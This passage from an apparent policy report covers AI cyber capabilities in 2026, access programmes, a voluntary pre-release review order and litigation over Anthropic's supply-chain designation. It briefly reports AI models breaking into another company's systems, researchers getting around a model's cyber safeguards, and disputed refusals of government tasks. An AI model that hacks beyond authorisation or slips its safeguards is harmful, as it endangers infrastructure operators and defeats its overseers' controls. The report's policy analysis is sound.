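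In December, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) similarly warned against reading Zero Energy as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks unaided. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he noted the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

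There is less evidence about the machinery that runs physical infrastructure. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that models tested by the consultancy Booz Allen in an isolated laboratory of industrial equipment met every objective in eight scenarios. Starting from a compromised outer system, they reached the control network in just over 16 minutes. This and the Cooling Tower result make it hard to argue that an industrial system's unfamiliarity is a barrier in itself. Neither test involved a working plant with operators who could notice a problem and take manual control.

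An attacker could use such a model to reach infrastructure on a large scale in two ways, and the evidence for them differs. The first is to break into one operator's network after another, which the ranges imitate. There is strong evidence that this works on neglected networks, but it is unproven on monitored ones. The second is to find one flaw in software that thousands of operators share, such as the wolfSSL flaw. Here the evidence comes from real code, in which Mythos Preview found flaws that outside firms confirmed.

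### Whether patching keeps pace

Finding a flaw helps defenders only if somebody fixes it and users install the fix. By May 22, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws Anthropic had reported. Anthropic had not yet reported another 827 confirmed flaws, and more than 4,000 of the model's other findings still needed human review.

The count is low partly because software companies and researchers conventionally allow 90 days before they make a flaw public, and much of that period had still to run. Some maintainers also fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic probably missed a few patches. But the company also acknowledged a shortage of people. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and careless AI-generated bug reports were already swamping maintainers, some of whom asked Anthropic to slow down.

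Organisations that pay engineers to maintain their own code did much better. Mozilla fixed all 271 of its flaws before release. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, shipped more than five times its usual number of patches in one release. Business customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic product that scans code with a publicly available model, patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. The delay is therefore worst in volunteer-run software, which the well-staffed companies also depend on.

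A patch can increase the danger for a while, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what the flaw was. Mythos Preview is good at turning known flaws into attacks, so a hospital that takes a month to install updates is exposed to a flaw its supplier has just revealed. The NCSC now advises organisations to patch within hours. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that the NCSC saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks after September 2026, and that the weaknesses involved were old. The attackers had become faster and more persistent at low cost.

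### A steady trend or a jump

Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, told a House subcommittee on June 4 that none of this should have come as a surprise. The forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI. *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026) relies mainly on an early 2025 forecast that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, would rise from about 60% to 87% by early 2026. The leading models scored around 80% at the start of 2026, and Mythos Preview later scored 93%, only a little above the forecast.

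Meserole also traced AI's discovery of flaws in real software. An AI agent found and patched one in the SQLite database in 2024. In 2025, researchers at Berkeley used AI models to find 15 zero-days, and Google's Big Sleep agent found about 20. These examples show that the ability existed before Mythos Preview, but they are weaker evidence of a smooth trend. An increase from about 20 flaws to thousands within a year is very steep, even allowing for Anthropic's greater search effort.

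AISI's measurements, which cover hacking specifically, fit the idea of a jump better. AISI estimates how long a task a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

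The size of the break is uncertain because the test had too few hard tasks to measure the two models. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six in every attempt. On general software tasks, figures from the research group METR give a doubling time of 4.2 months without Mythos Preview and 4 months with it, which supports Meserole's view.

The direction of progress was foreseeable, but even the people who measure it did not predict its speed. AISI had expected that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Meserole used the trend to argue for strengthening existing channels between industry and government, without endorsing any particular law. But a steady trend is, if anything, a better reason for permanent oversight than a single jump,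 since it means each year's models will outdo the last.

OpenAI's ratings of its own models illustrate how quickly cyber capabilities advanced. Its safety policy reserves the highest cyber rating, Critical, for a model that can develop working zero-day attacks on many hardened critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general instruction. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower. In August, four months after Mythos Preview appeared, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical rating for Astra, and it delayed the model's release. It called Astra's abilities a significant increase over GPT-5.6 Sol's.

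### How far open-weight models lag

Anthropic could restrict Mythos Preview because it alone held the weights. That control lasts only until someone publishes the weights of a comparable model. AISI found that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the closed models whose results they matched. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

The range of 4 to 7 months comes from two kinds of test. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, matched the best closed models of February on short hacking tasks, but on longer simulated attacks it got only as far as a model from November 2025. AISI puts less weight on the simulated attacks because it had fewer of them. The open models were also cheaper to run. At list prices, a full attempt at a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The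 testers repeated their request when DeepSeek's model refused a task.

The estimated lag depends on which abilities are tested. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests AI models, estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind across all kinds of ability, while AISI estimated a five-month lag on short hacking tasks. AISI cautioned that its figures could not predict how soon an open model would match Mythos Preview, which improved on earlier models by an unusually large margin.

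The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16 and promised to publish its weights by July 27. In a joint UK and US test, it performed well below the leading models (CAISI, 2026). On 41 flaws in the Chrome software that runs web pages' code, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so about 20 times. In The Last Ones, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

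But Kimi K3 also completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, little more than three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. One success in ten is weak evidence that it matches Mythos Preview, which originally succeeded three times. The average number of steps it completed was much closer to the 16 completed by Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February, which suggests a lag of about five months. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

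A developer that withholds a dangerous model therefore gives everyone else months to prepare. Haigh expected open models comparable to Astra during 2027. Restricting access may lengthen that time slightly by limiting distillation, in which rivals train their own models on a stronger model's answers. They have fewer chances to do this when only vetted organisations can query the stronger model. Meserole pointed out that distillation passes on a model's abilities without its safeguards.

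### Who got access

Anthropic chose which organisations joined Project Glasswing, and each used Mythos Preview on software it built or maintained. The first group included Amazon Web Services, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks, according to Capacity's *Anthropic takes Project Glasswing to critical infrastructure operators in 15 countries* (2026). Partners shared methods with one another and worked with outside firms to sort real flaws from false alarms. For open-source projects outside the programme, Anthropic or a security firm reproduced each flaw, checked that nobody had already fixed it, and sent the maintainers a report.

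On June 2, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was adding about 150 organisations, bringing the total to around 200. They were based in more than 15 countries, and access for customers abroad soon became a separate dispute. The new group included organisations in power, water, health care, communications and hardware, sectors that had been scarce in the first group. Every member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic said it chose organisations based on whether a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and it estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure* noted that the company did not identify the new partners or their countries.

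Anthropic also ran a looser scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, which let security professionals use its publicly available models for legitimate work, such as authorised test attacks, without some of the usual safeguards. The company planned to use the scheme to offer abilities like those of Mythos Preview to many more organisations for specific defensive tasks.

OpenAI had begun with that approach. It introduced Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, two months before Glasswing, to give trusted security practitioners more capable tools. The public could use GPT-5.5 with its safeguards on, and OpenAI loosened the restrictions for users it had vetted. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that in August the company offered GPT-5.6-Cyber to vetted defenders and expanded Daybreak, its programme for supplying them with models and other tools.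 Defenders had been complaining that the leading models refused too many of their requests.

OpenAI's approach reaches more people, but it depends on safeguards that can distinguish defenders from attackers. Both often make the same requests, since a defender may need a working attack to prove that a flaw is serious. Anthropic conceded in May that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. Withholding the model reduces the reliance on safeguards, but it also shuts out nearly everyone with a good reason to use it.

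CISA reportedly had no access to Mythos Preview that spring, and nothing obliged Anthropic to provide it. Britain's AISI had tested the model before release, though the two agencies are not exact counterparts because AISI's job is to test models. CISA is supposed to warn utilities and hospitals about new threats, and it would have had to do so without trying the model. The operators it advises would still have received fixes from software makers, and the understaffed agency might have struggled to make much use of the model.

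Press reports also described people using Mythos Preview without authorisation through one of Anthropic's vendors. This is less serious than the theft of weights, because a developer can close an account but cannot recall stolen weights. It does show that more people may be able to reach a model than are on a short list of approved partners, since each partner has contractors with their own staff. Anthropic's security requirements for its partners protect the model only as well as the least careful partner applies them.

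### Picking winners among defenders

Critics of these programmes objected that private companies were choosing which defenders would be safe. The first Glasswing partners were among the richest technology firms and banks in the world. Some sell security products, so early use of the best bug-finding tool may have given them an advantage over smaller competitors in addition to protecting them. Small utilities, rural hospitals and most of the volunteers who maintain open-source software had no comparable help.

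These are the organisations that Meserole considered most at risk. Skilled attackers used to ignore many small operators in water, energy, health care and local government because the reward did not justify the effort. Automation reduces that effort, and thin defences and outdated systems then make these operators attractive targets. Anthropic preferred partners whose failure could affect 100 million people, which would seldom favour a town's water supplier. Maintainers had almost the opposite problem, because they received many findings from the model and often lacked the time to deal with them.

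Restrictions can also push defenders towards open-weight models, which nobody controls. In *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini explain that their security company, Hacktron, tests these models because the developer of a closed model might lose the right to export it, or might add hidden limits that make it worse at security work without users being able to tell why. They found that open models still trailed the best closed ones by a narrow and shrinking margin. Hacktron sells its own security tools and has an interest in the question, but its worry about depending on a supplier who can change the product overnight is reasonable, and would be for a hospital too.

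One argument for releasing a model in stages is that organizations depend on their software suppliers to fix flaws. A hospital does not write its operating system, its browser or the code in its medical scanners, and usually cannot repair them. If Microsoft or the Linux developers fix a flaw, every hospital that installs the update benefits. A few dozen software makers can therefore protect far more people than the same number of hospitals could by scanning their own networks. Many of the partners added in June were software suppliers, including nonprofits whose code governments and companies rely on.

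General release in April would also have given attackers the model when more than 99% of the flaws had no patch. Small operators would have suffered most, because they are the slowest to install updates and the least able to detect an intruder. Giving each of them the model would have been of limited help, because someone has to check its findings and few small utilities employ anyone who can. For those outside the programme, Anthropic worked with Alpha-Omega, an open-source security project, to help maintainers process bug reports, and gave qualifying customers' security teams the scanning tools that it and its partners had developed.

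These arguments justify a delay better than they justify the way companies chose who got early access. A power company can be refused access without learning why, and it can't compare its case with those of partners whose names are secret. Anthropic had good commercial reasons to favour large customers, even if others were more vulnerable, and no public duty to do otherwise. There is no evidence that this led it to choose badly, but outsiders had little means of checking. An executive order issued on the day of the June expansion began to give the government a role in such choices.

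The delay was also too short for a programme the size of Project Glasswing to reach most defenders. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies could release them without safeguards against misuse. Project Glasswing had about 200 members two months after launch, while Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

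## June to September 2026: the executive order on voluntary review before release

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, invites developers to let the government examine their most cyber-capable models before any outside partner receives them. Although developers may refuse, the order was a change of course for an administration that had spent well over a year removing AI rules and opposing state ones.

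### How the order came about

The law firm Ropes & Gray recounts that Trump revoked President Biden's order in January 2025, then promoted exports of American AI, told agencies in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws, and proposed a single national standard to Congress in March 2026. Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that by early May, White House officials had briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans. Some officials wanted the government to have first access to new models but no power to block them. The White House's cyber office was working on a stricter requirement, absent from the signed order, that the Pentagon test models before federal, state or local governments used them.

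Trump planned to sign an earlier draft on May 21 but cancelled the ceremony because he worried that the order would weaken America's lead in AI. Some accounts wrongly say he signed it that day.

The rejected draft provided for a 90-day review, which The Next Web described as mandatory and Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) described as voluntary. The Next Web also wrote that the draft gave the government formal authority to evaluate frontier models. Both reported that the final version cut the period to 30 days, which Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* called a compromise between the administration's national-security and anti-regulation factions.

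David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, called the cut a "game changer". He argued that companies could fit a 30-day review around their other preparations and still release models on time. Whether they can depends on their plans, because the 30 days run up to the date when trusted partners receive the model, not to its public release. If a company would otherwise have given partners the model at once, the review could delay their access by a month, including access for the defenders who are supposed to get a head start. Open-weight models were only 4 to 7 months behind, so a 90-day review could have used up much of that head start.

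### What section 3 provides

Section 3 of the White House executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA 60 days to produce a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework.

The benchmark tests how well a model can hack and has a threshold above which the model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director (the President's chief cybersecurity adviser), the President's science adviser and CISA's director. The order sets no compute threshold, so it can cover a dangerous model trained with too little computing power to fall under the 10^26 rules. Government testers also have no commercial reason to avoid finding a dangerous ability, though a developer that doesn't want to know can choose not to ask them for a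 test.

The framework offers developers three things:

- They can ask the government whether a model under development is covered.
- They can give officials access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners".
- They can work with officials to choose the partners that will get early access.

Section 3(c) adds that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This gives developers only limited protection, because the clause limits only section 3, and section 5 leaves agencies' other legal powers intact and gives nobody a right to enforce the order in court.

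Suppose a developer finishes training a closed model in early August. It plans to give the model to 50 software makers and utilities on October 1 and sell it to the public in November.

| Stage | What happens | Can the developer decline? |
|---|---|---|
| Early August | The developer asks whether the model is likely to be covered | Yes. The order does not oblige it to tell officials that the model exists |
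| Mid-August | The NSA tests the model and its director designates it as covered | Yes, by not submitting the model. If it does submit, the order provides no appeal against the result |
| September 1 to 30 | Officials examine the model under agreed security terms | Yes. It can also offer fewer than 30 days |
| Late September | The developer and officials agree on the 50 partners | Yes. It can keep its own list |
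| October 1 | The partners receive the model | It needs no approval, even if officials have found a serious danger or have not finished testing |
| November | The developer releases the model to the public | It needs no approval, and the order sets no further review |

Officials who found something alarming in September could try to persuade the developer to wait, or look for a power under some other law.

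### The clearinghouse for software flaws

Section 2(d) of the order also tells the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for the flaws that AI models find, working with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director, and in voluntary collaboration with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. Its tasks are to stop organisations from duplicating or disrupting one another's scans, confirm that reported flaws are real, decide which are most urgent, and coordinate the patches. A separate clause asks CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Project Glasswing had mostly missed such operators.

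The White House announced the clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, on July 14, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). CyberScoop reported that the administration said it was already receiving information about flaws and prioritising patches. The clearinghouse could relieve volunteer maintainers who were receiving more bug reports than they could check, but only if somebody pays for the extra work. The White House (2026) said the project relies on the government's existing authorities and resources. The Congressional Research Service noted in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the Treasury had not specifically requested clearinghouse funding in the 2027 budget.

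Companies also have to be willing to report their weaknesses. The Treasury had already promised banks that it would keep their scan results private and away from regulators. American Banker's *The catch in Trump’s new bank cybersecurity hub* pointed out that this promise fits badly with a clearinghouse that shares findings across agencies. Avi Gesser, a lawyer who advises financial firms, told the paper that the biggest risk was handing over details of sensitive flaws without knowing who would see them. Ropes & Gray warned that a company's opponents in a lawsuit might later subpoena the data. The 2015 information-sharing act may protect participants, if Congress renews it. A central store of unpatched flaws would also be an attractive target for foreign spies.

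### CAISI's test agreements

The government was already testing some models before release. CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The Congressional Research Service noted that the earlier agreements did not provide for publishing test results or include every frontier developer.

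The executive order did not cancel these agreements, but it moved the most important decision, whether a model is covered, to the NSA's director. The order does not name CAISI, and it gives the Commerce Department, acting through CAISI's parent agency, only a consulting role.

Choosing the NSA has advantages, because its staff know how real attackers work and can compare a model's abilities with secret intelligence. But the NSA spies on foreign networks as well as protecting American ones, so it may want to use the models it tests. Three days after the order, Trump issued a memorandum telling national-security agencies to make the most advanced frontier models widely available to their staff. The order leaves it to the framework to set any limits on how officials may use a submitted model. The law firm Ropes & Gray said that foreign developers, or their governments, may object to giving a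 model to an American intelligence agency.

### The framework that officials did not publish

The White House finished the framework by its August 1 deadline. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On August 4 officials went through the final version with invited companies and told them the administration would not publish it. A second Axios *Scoop* (2026), from September, reports that attendees at the August meeting could not scan or photograph the document, so companies were relying largely on memory.

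Outsiders know about the framework mainly from people briefed on those meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it defines a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks, but does not clearly define those capabilities or risks. Officials from several agencies are expected to take part in a review. The government would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and log their access.

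Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. This makes the tests more realistic, since a model's abilities can change considerably in its last weeks of development, as later tests of Mythos Preview showed. But it also leaves the developer little time to fix problems and makes it harder to do the review alongside other work, as Sacks had suggested.

The framework excludes open-weight models and states that nothing in it restricts them once they are public. The exclusion protects open research and avoids a rule that foreign developers would ignore. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes lobbyist Joseph Hoefer as saying the framework was never going to be the right tool for Chinese models such as Kimi K3. But the exclusion also covers American open-weight models, for which review before release matters most because nobody can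 recall published weights.

The framework has no process for companies to tell the public about harm that a model causes before its release. The gap was obvious by August, because OpenAI had confirmed in July that its models had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

On September 10, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration still hadn't published the framework or indicated when it might. By then Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had sued for the text under the Freedom of Information Act. On October 30 the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the government's index of the records, which lists a seven-page framework dated July 31. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information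 on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government refused despite an agreement the two sides reached in September.

One of the government's grounds was an exemption for information classified to protect national security. But in August, a White House official had defended the decision not to publish by telling Axios that the administration did not have to broadcast everything that was unclassified. As of November 6, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions.

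### Which models went through review

OpenAI's Astra is the clearest known case. In early September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had submitted the model for review and that the process had been "productive". Neither the government nor a developer has to disclose a review or its results, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials found a problem or OpenAI changed anything in response.

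Other evidence suggests that officials reviewed more models than this. The index lists 28 messages to AI companies between June 25 and September 17, each naming trusted partners that officials had cleared to use a covered model before its release. The first came more than a month before the date on the framework, so officials were approving partners before they had finished writing the rules.

Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, citing Politico, reports that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September not to give Britain's AISI their newest models until American officials had tested them. An unnamed official called this "our policy with every new frontier model". ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on September 22.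 The request implies that American testers would see such models, but neither company had confirmed it to ITPro.

### Whether a secret threshold is fair

Nobody outside the government can challenge a classified benchmark the way companies can challenge a published draft in an ordinary rule-making. A developer also may not know whether the threshold applies to a model before submitting it. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, objected that the order requires no unclassified report to Congress and gives the Government Accountability Office no role. She acknowledged that the main reason for secrecy is that adversaries could use a published benchmark to work out which attacks the government can and cannot detect. A developer might also train a model to score just below a known threshold.

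Those are good reasons to hide the test questions, but weaker reasons to hide everything else. Britain's AISI publishes models' scores, its general methods and the limits of its tests without revealing the solutions. The NSA could do something similar and let outside experts with security clearances check its work.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no independent expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory assess the models, while the agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and defence contracts, and do not depend on AI developers for money. But an extra assessor would take time out of a 30-day review and would not give developers a way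 to appeal.

### Whether the agencies have enough staff

CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The Commerce Department hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months. The administration renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and by November the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. CISA was still replacing the staff it had lost.

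The order relies on existing budgets, although it directs the government's personnel office to expand a scheme for hiring cybersecurity specialists. The NSA, which leads the technical work, also has far more hacking expertise than CAISI. Thirty days should be enough to run existing tests, since the newest OpenAI model typically needed less than a day for AISI's hardest simulated network. But AISI spent five months building that network. If the American agencies lack the staff to keep making harder tests, they will end up using tests that every new model passes.

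Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared political appointees would soften findings to suit the industry. Others thought being closer to the President might bring CAISI more attention and money.

### Who chooses the trusted partners

Early access to a covered model is valuable, and the order contains no criteria for deciding who gets it. As Tom's Hardware pointed out, the agencies that review a model also help choose its partners. This leaves room for favouritism. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* argues that the administration has already played companies off against one another and retaliated against AI developers that refused some uses of their technology.

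It is unclear how much control officials took. In July, Constantin wrote in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026) that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The government's index lists the partners as derived from confidential customer lists, which suggests that developers proposed names and officials approved them. That would be less control than Constantin described, but officials could still exclude a company by leaving it off the approved list. The index does not show how often they did so.

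The government argues that naming the partners would reveal confidential business information and endanger national security. Attackers might want to know which companies were testing a new model on their own software, but this does not explain why the selection criteria must also be secret. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the government publish criteria based on what an organisation does, and that agencies approve individual partners. A hospital or power company could then see whether it met the criteria. Having officials and developers choose partners together could still be better than letting developers choose alone, if officials used their role to include small operators.

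Secrecy also affects competition among developers. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) noted that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the August preview. Semafor reported fears that companies without a briefing would not volunteer for a review they knew little about. Most small developers have no reason to take part yet, since the framework covers only the most advanced closed models. But a start-up catching up with the leaders would still have to prepare for rules that its largest competitors helped edit.

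### Whether developers can really refuse

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the framework a "de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's policy. Ropes & Gray made a similar but more cautious argument that when most of an industry joins a voluntary scheme, it tends to become the standard for judging every company, and those that stay out may face informal pressure.

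In reply, the administration points to the text of the order, which imposes no penalty for refusing review and gives officials no veto. A true licence would let the government stop a release by withholding approval. As written, Trump's order also demands less of developers than Biden's, which required them to report their training plans and test results.

Some critics worry that the order is too weak. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, told Fortune (2026) that the country can't regulate its most important technology with "secret, voluntary rules". The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short to find the risks.

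Both groups may be right, but about different companies. A source told Axios that the framework relies on developers wanting to be in the government's "good graces". OpenAI and Anthropic have strong reasons to want that, and Anthropic appears to have complied even with the request about Britain, which the order does not mention. A developer that cares less about the government's goodwill can release a dangerous model without telling the government, and the order provides no way to stop it.

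The companies also knew that the government might have other ways to pressure them. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic cut off foreign users of two models.

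## February to July 2026: government orders against Anthropic

Twice in four months, the administration used powers against Anthropic that Congress had not written with AI developers in mind. In late February, the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk after a dispute over contract terms, and on June 12 the Commerce Department issued its order against the company.

### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

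US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. The dispute began that autumn. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction on the military's use of Claude and to accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Hacking was not in dispute, since the military's usage policy already allowed offensive cyber operations.

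Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI could do. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth did not want a supplier to have a veto over the military. On February 24 he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The second threat implied that the company was essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with calling it a supply-chain risk.

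The designation came in steps, so some accounts date it to February and others to March. On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company. The formal determinations followed on March 3, and the Pentagon notified Anthropic the next day. Anthropic (2026) said in its appeal brief that it did not receive one of the determinations until March 19.

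Hegseth relied on two laws about suppliers who might tamper with government systems, and Anthropic had to challenge them in separate courts.

| | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit |
| Early ruling | Suspended the designation on March 26 | Left the designation in force on April 8 |
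| Main ruling | Unlawful (August 27) | Lawful, by two votes to one (September 25) |
| Latest known position | Permanent injunction against the government | In force while Anthropic seeks a rehearing by the full court |

Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, called the government's record "slim". All of the government's reasoning was in a four-page memorandum, which an official wrote after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. The government first argued that Anthropic could tamper with Claude through a back door once the military was running it, but later dropped that argument and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. Its remaining justification was a lack of trust in Anthropic, which officials attributed to the company's hostility in the press and its criticism of the Pentagon's views. Lin ruled that the government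 had illegally punished Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair process beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not meet section 3252's definition of a supply-chain risk.

The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under FASCSA. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Claude had already refused some tasks from government users, so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system built on it would fail when needed. Katsas also held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority did not think FASCSA required malice by the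 supplier, and that it excused the rushed process because war with Iran began within days of the dispute.

The refusals are weaker evidence than they sound. The one that government lawyers repeatedly cited in California involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Katsas's point about future versions was stronger, because a company without a back door can still train its next model to refuse more. But every AI supplier can do that, and Anthropic differed mainly in being open about what it would refuse. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had meant the law for threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries. She warned that contractors would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat.

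The surviving designation is narrower for contractors than Hegseth's original ban, which also covered business unrelated to the military. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a law firm, advises that companies with the relevant contract clauses may have to identify and report where they use Claude in government work, and stop using it there if the Pentagon tells them to. It is less clear whether this extends to routine office work. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that Anthropic gave the court evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

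Both cases may continue. In August, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) said the government was likely to appeal Lin's ruling, though the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* later reported no further action in California. In Washington, Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Such requests rarely succeed, but Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that this one would, because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

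### Federal contracts as a means of oversight

Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed using the government's buying power differently, by making security review a condition of federal contracts. Even Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own AI suppliers, so agencies could probably impose such a condition without a licensing law. Publishing the condition in advance and applying it to every bidder would avoid much of what went wrong in February, when officials penalised one company after negotiations failed.

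A developer that sells nothing to the government could ignore a contract condition, and one that failed the review could still release its model to the public. Losing a contract might also cost a developer little. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million, while investors had recently valued Anthropic at $965 billion. The designation threatened much larger sums because it also affected contractors. A security condition that covered contractors' AI suppliers would have similar force, and officials could misuse it in similar ways.

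Procurement can also weaken safeguards. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, which required developers to give up their restrictions on lawful uses.

### The order of June 12

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on June 9. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards to block dangerous cyber work. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to trusted Project Glasswing partners. Within days, researchers at Amazon found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Keeping Pace News' *Lessons Being Learned with Fable* reports that Amazon told senior officials about it on the evening of June 11. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. the next day, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

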